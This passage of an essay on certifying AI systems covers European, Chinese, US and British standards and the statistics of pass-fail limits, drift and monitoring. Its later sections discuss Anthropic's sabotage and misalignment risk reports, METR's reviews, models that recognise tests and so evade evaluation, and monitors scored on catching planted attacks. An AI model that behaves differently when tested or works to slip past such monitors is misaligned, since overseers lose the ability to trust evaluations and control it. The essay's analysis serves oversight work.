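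By late 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was developing 35 more, according to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal. The major titles include technical reports on conformity assessment, data governance and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. None of the major titles is a standard for measuring accuracy or robustness.

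EN 18286:2026 is the first standard written to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it. The Estonian standards body EVS expects it to help especially with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Europe's first harmonised AI standard therefore concerns how a company organises its work, and a company can follow it without knowing whether a 4.2% rate of dangerous answers is acceptable.

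Product requirements are coming more slowly. A draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went out for public comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal, which is closer to what a tester needs.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed some drafts to skip the final formal vote if the public comment stage goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will then deal with the comments in the next version, and calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The shortcut is understandable when companies are waiting, but a laboratory could end up using a test method with a flaw that somebody had already pointed out.

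Who writes the standards matters most if they set limits. Engineers from AI companies may be well placed to say how to measure a failure rate, but they have an interest in how high a rate the standard allows. A document from the European Ombudsman describes a complainant's questions to the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

### China, the United States and Britain

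China was already using numerical limits for generative AI before it issued its metrology guideline. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, a technical document for companies assessing their services before registering them with the authorities. Assessors must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse. So that a service can't do well by refusing everything, it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer.

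These limits apply to the measured rates, so the decision rule is simple acceptance. With 1,000 independent questions, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would pass the 90% limit about one time in six. The list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values", so the document sets a percentage for a requirement that still depends on political judgement. Companies may do the assessment themselves or hire someone else. The reference datasets planned under the metrology guideline could eventually let the authorities check how strict each assessor is.

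China has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081, so a Chinese company can have a certified management system too.

The United States has no general federal certificate for AI systems. Companies can follow NIST's voluntary framework, hire a testing company or seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and buyers can require any of these in a contract. Some local rules are binding. New York City requires an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for certain automated hiring tools. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the auditor reports an impact ratio of 30/40, or 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published ratio is low, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

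Britain also relies mainly on voluntary assurance. In a September 2025 roadmap, the government favoured introducing professional certification for AI assessors before any general scheme for certifying their methods. This order makes some sense, because accrediting a laboratory to follow a method means little if nobody has shown that the method is valid. But without an agreed test, two qualified assessors may still reach different verdicts.

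### What ends a certificate's validity

A certificate applies to the product the laboratory tested, when used for the stated purpose. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses listed in Annex III. Both periods are much longer than a chatbot version stays in use.

Updates are the most obvious reason for a certificate to lapse earlier. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers of systems that keep learning can avoid a new assessment for planned changes by describing them in advance. A useful plan would include a test as well as the changes. For instance, the medicines chatbot's developer could commit to rerunning a set of hidden questions after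 each update and withdrawing any version that measured above 4.0%.

A new use can invalidate a result without any change to the software. The earlier chatbot gave dangerous answers to 2% of dose questions and 10% of drug-combination questions. Its overall rate was 3.6% because only 20% of the questions concerned combinations. If a hospital starts using it for elderly patients who take many medicines, and half the questions concern combinations, the rate rises to 6%, which is above the 5% limit.

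Drift is a similar change that happens gradually. In this example, the chatbot exceeds the limit once combination questions make up more than 37.5% of the total. An operator could watch for that by counting question types, which takes much less work than grading answers. Counting would not detect other kinds of drift, such as new medical advice that makes old answers dangerous.

NIST's AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is about measurement after deployment. Such monitoring can take weeks to show that a product exceeds its limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, the failure rate has risen to 6%, and pharmacists grade 500 randomly chosen answers a week. Even if every week's sample shows exactly 6%, the lower end of the 95% interval for the combined samples won't rise above 5% until the fifth week. By then, a chatbot that answers 200,000 questions a day would have given about 70,000 dangerous answers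 beyond what the limit allows. A regulator may therefore want a rule for suspending a product before the evidence is conclusive. Setting that rule again means choosing who bears the risk of error.

The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. If a high-risk system was on the market before the requirements apply, the amended rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The performance of an old hiring program could therefore drift for years without triggering an assessment, while a competitor that improves its program by significantly changing the design has to undergo one.

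### A judgement without a threshold

For some of the most serious risks, there is no agreed quantity to measure or limit to apply. Anthropic's assessment of whether its own models might cause a catastrophe is an example. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from its models' misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had moved from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These ratings are ordinal, so they show that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much.

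Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment the company hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the misalignment claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and an alignment assessment. Each line of evidence alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

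Several pieces of moderate evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they can fail separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and three checks each miss half of all such models but never raise a false alarm. If the model passes all three, the chance of misalignment falls to 3% if the checks are independent, but only to 11% if they all miss the same models. A model that recognises tests could cause this kind of shared error, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

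METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

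A pass-fail certificate would have hidden most of this. It would give the same verdict whether risk was low because of good safeguards or because the models were weak, but the second reason stops applying once the models improve. METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's review.

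A threshold doesn't always settle whether a system conforms. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that automate AI research, which it updated between its two 2026 risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Whether "plausibly crossed" should count as crossed depends on the decision rule. A cautious rule would treat it as a warning, while a rule modelled on speeding tickets would require stronger evidence.

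### Certificates and safety cases

Anthropic's report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. A certificate typically states that a product met certain requirements, while a safety case has to explain why meeting them, together with everything else known about the product, makes it safe.

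Safety cases have a clear advantage for severe harms that are too rare for a test of practical size to detect. A safety case can include other evidence, such as a lock that prevents the system from ordering medicines without a pharmacist's approval. It can also list the assumptions that, if false, would undermine the conclusion.

A long argument can contain errors that are hard to see, especially when its writers want a particular answer. A simple test with a fixed limit gives a company less room to persuade itself. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that caused the fire.

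Outsiders also need access to the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. A secret test has a similar problem, but a laboratory can at least publish the measurand, limit, result and uncertainty.

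Independent review has some force. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But such a finding has no fixed consequence. A shop has to stop using a scale if an accredited laboratory finds that it breaks the legal limit, whereas a developer whose argument fails a voluntary review can go on using its model.

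Pass-fail tests are better than a reasoned case where people can agree on a narrow quantity, check the answers and count enough failures. The medicines chatbot's rate of dangerous answers probably qualifies once a regulator defines "dangerous". A reasoned case is more honest for catastrophic misalignment, because a single score would imply knowledge that nobody has.

A regulator can also make tests part of a safety case. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because a monitor catches dangerous actions. The regulator could require the monitor to catch at least 90% of realistic planted attacks, with an outside laboratory choosing the attacks. If the monitor catches 184 of 200, the measured rate is 92%, which passes under simple acceptance. But the expanded uncertainty is about 3.8 percentage points, so a guard band of that size would raise the acceptance limit to 93.8%, and the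 monitor would fail. The developer would then have to improve the monitor, run more trials or find another argument. The regulator would need the power to keep the model out of use in the meantime.
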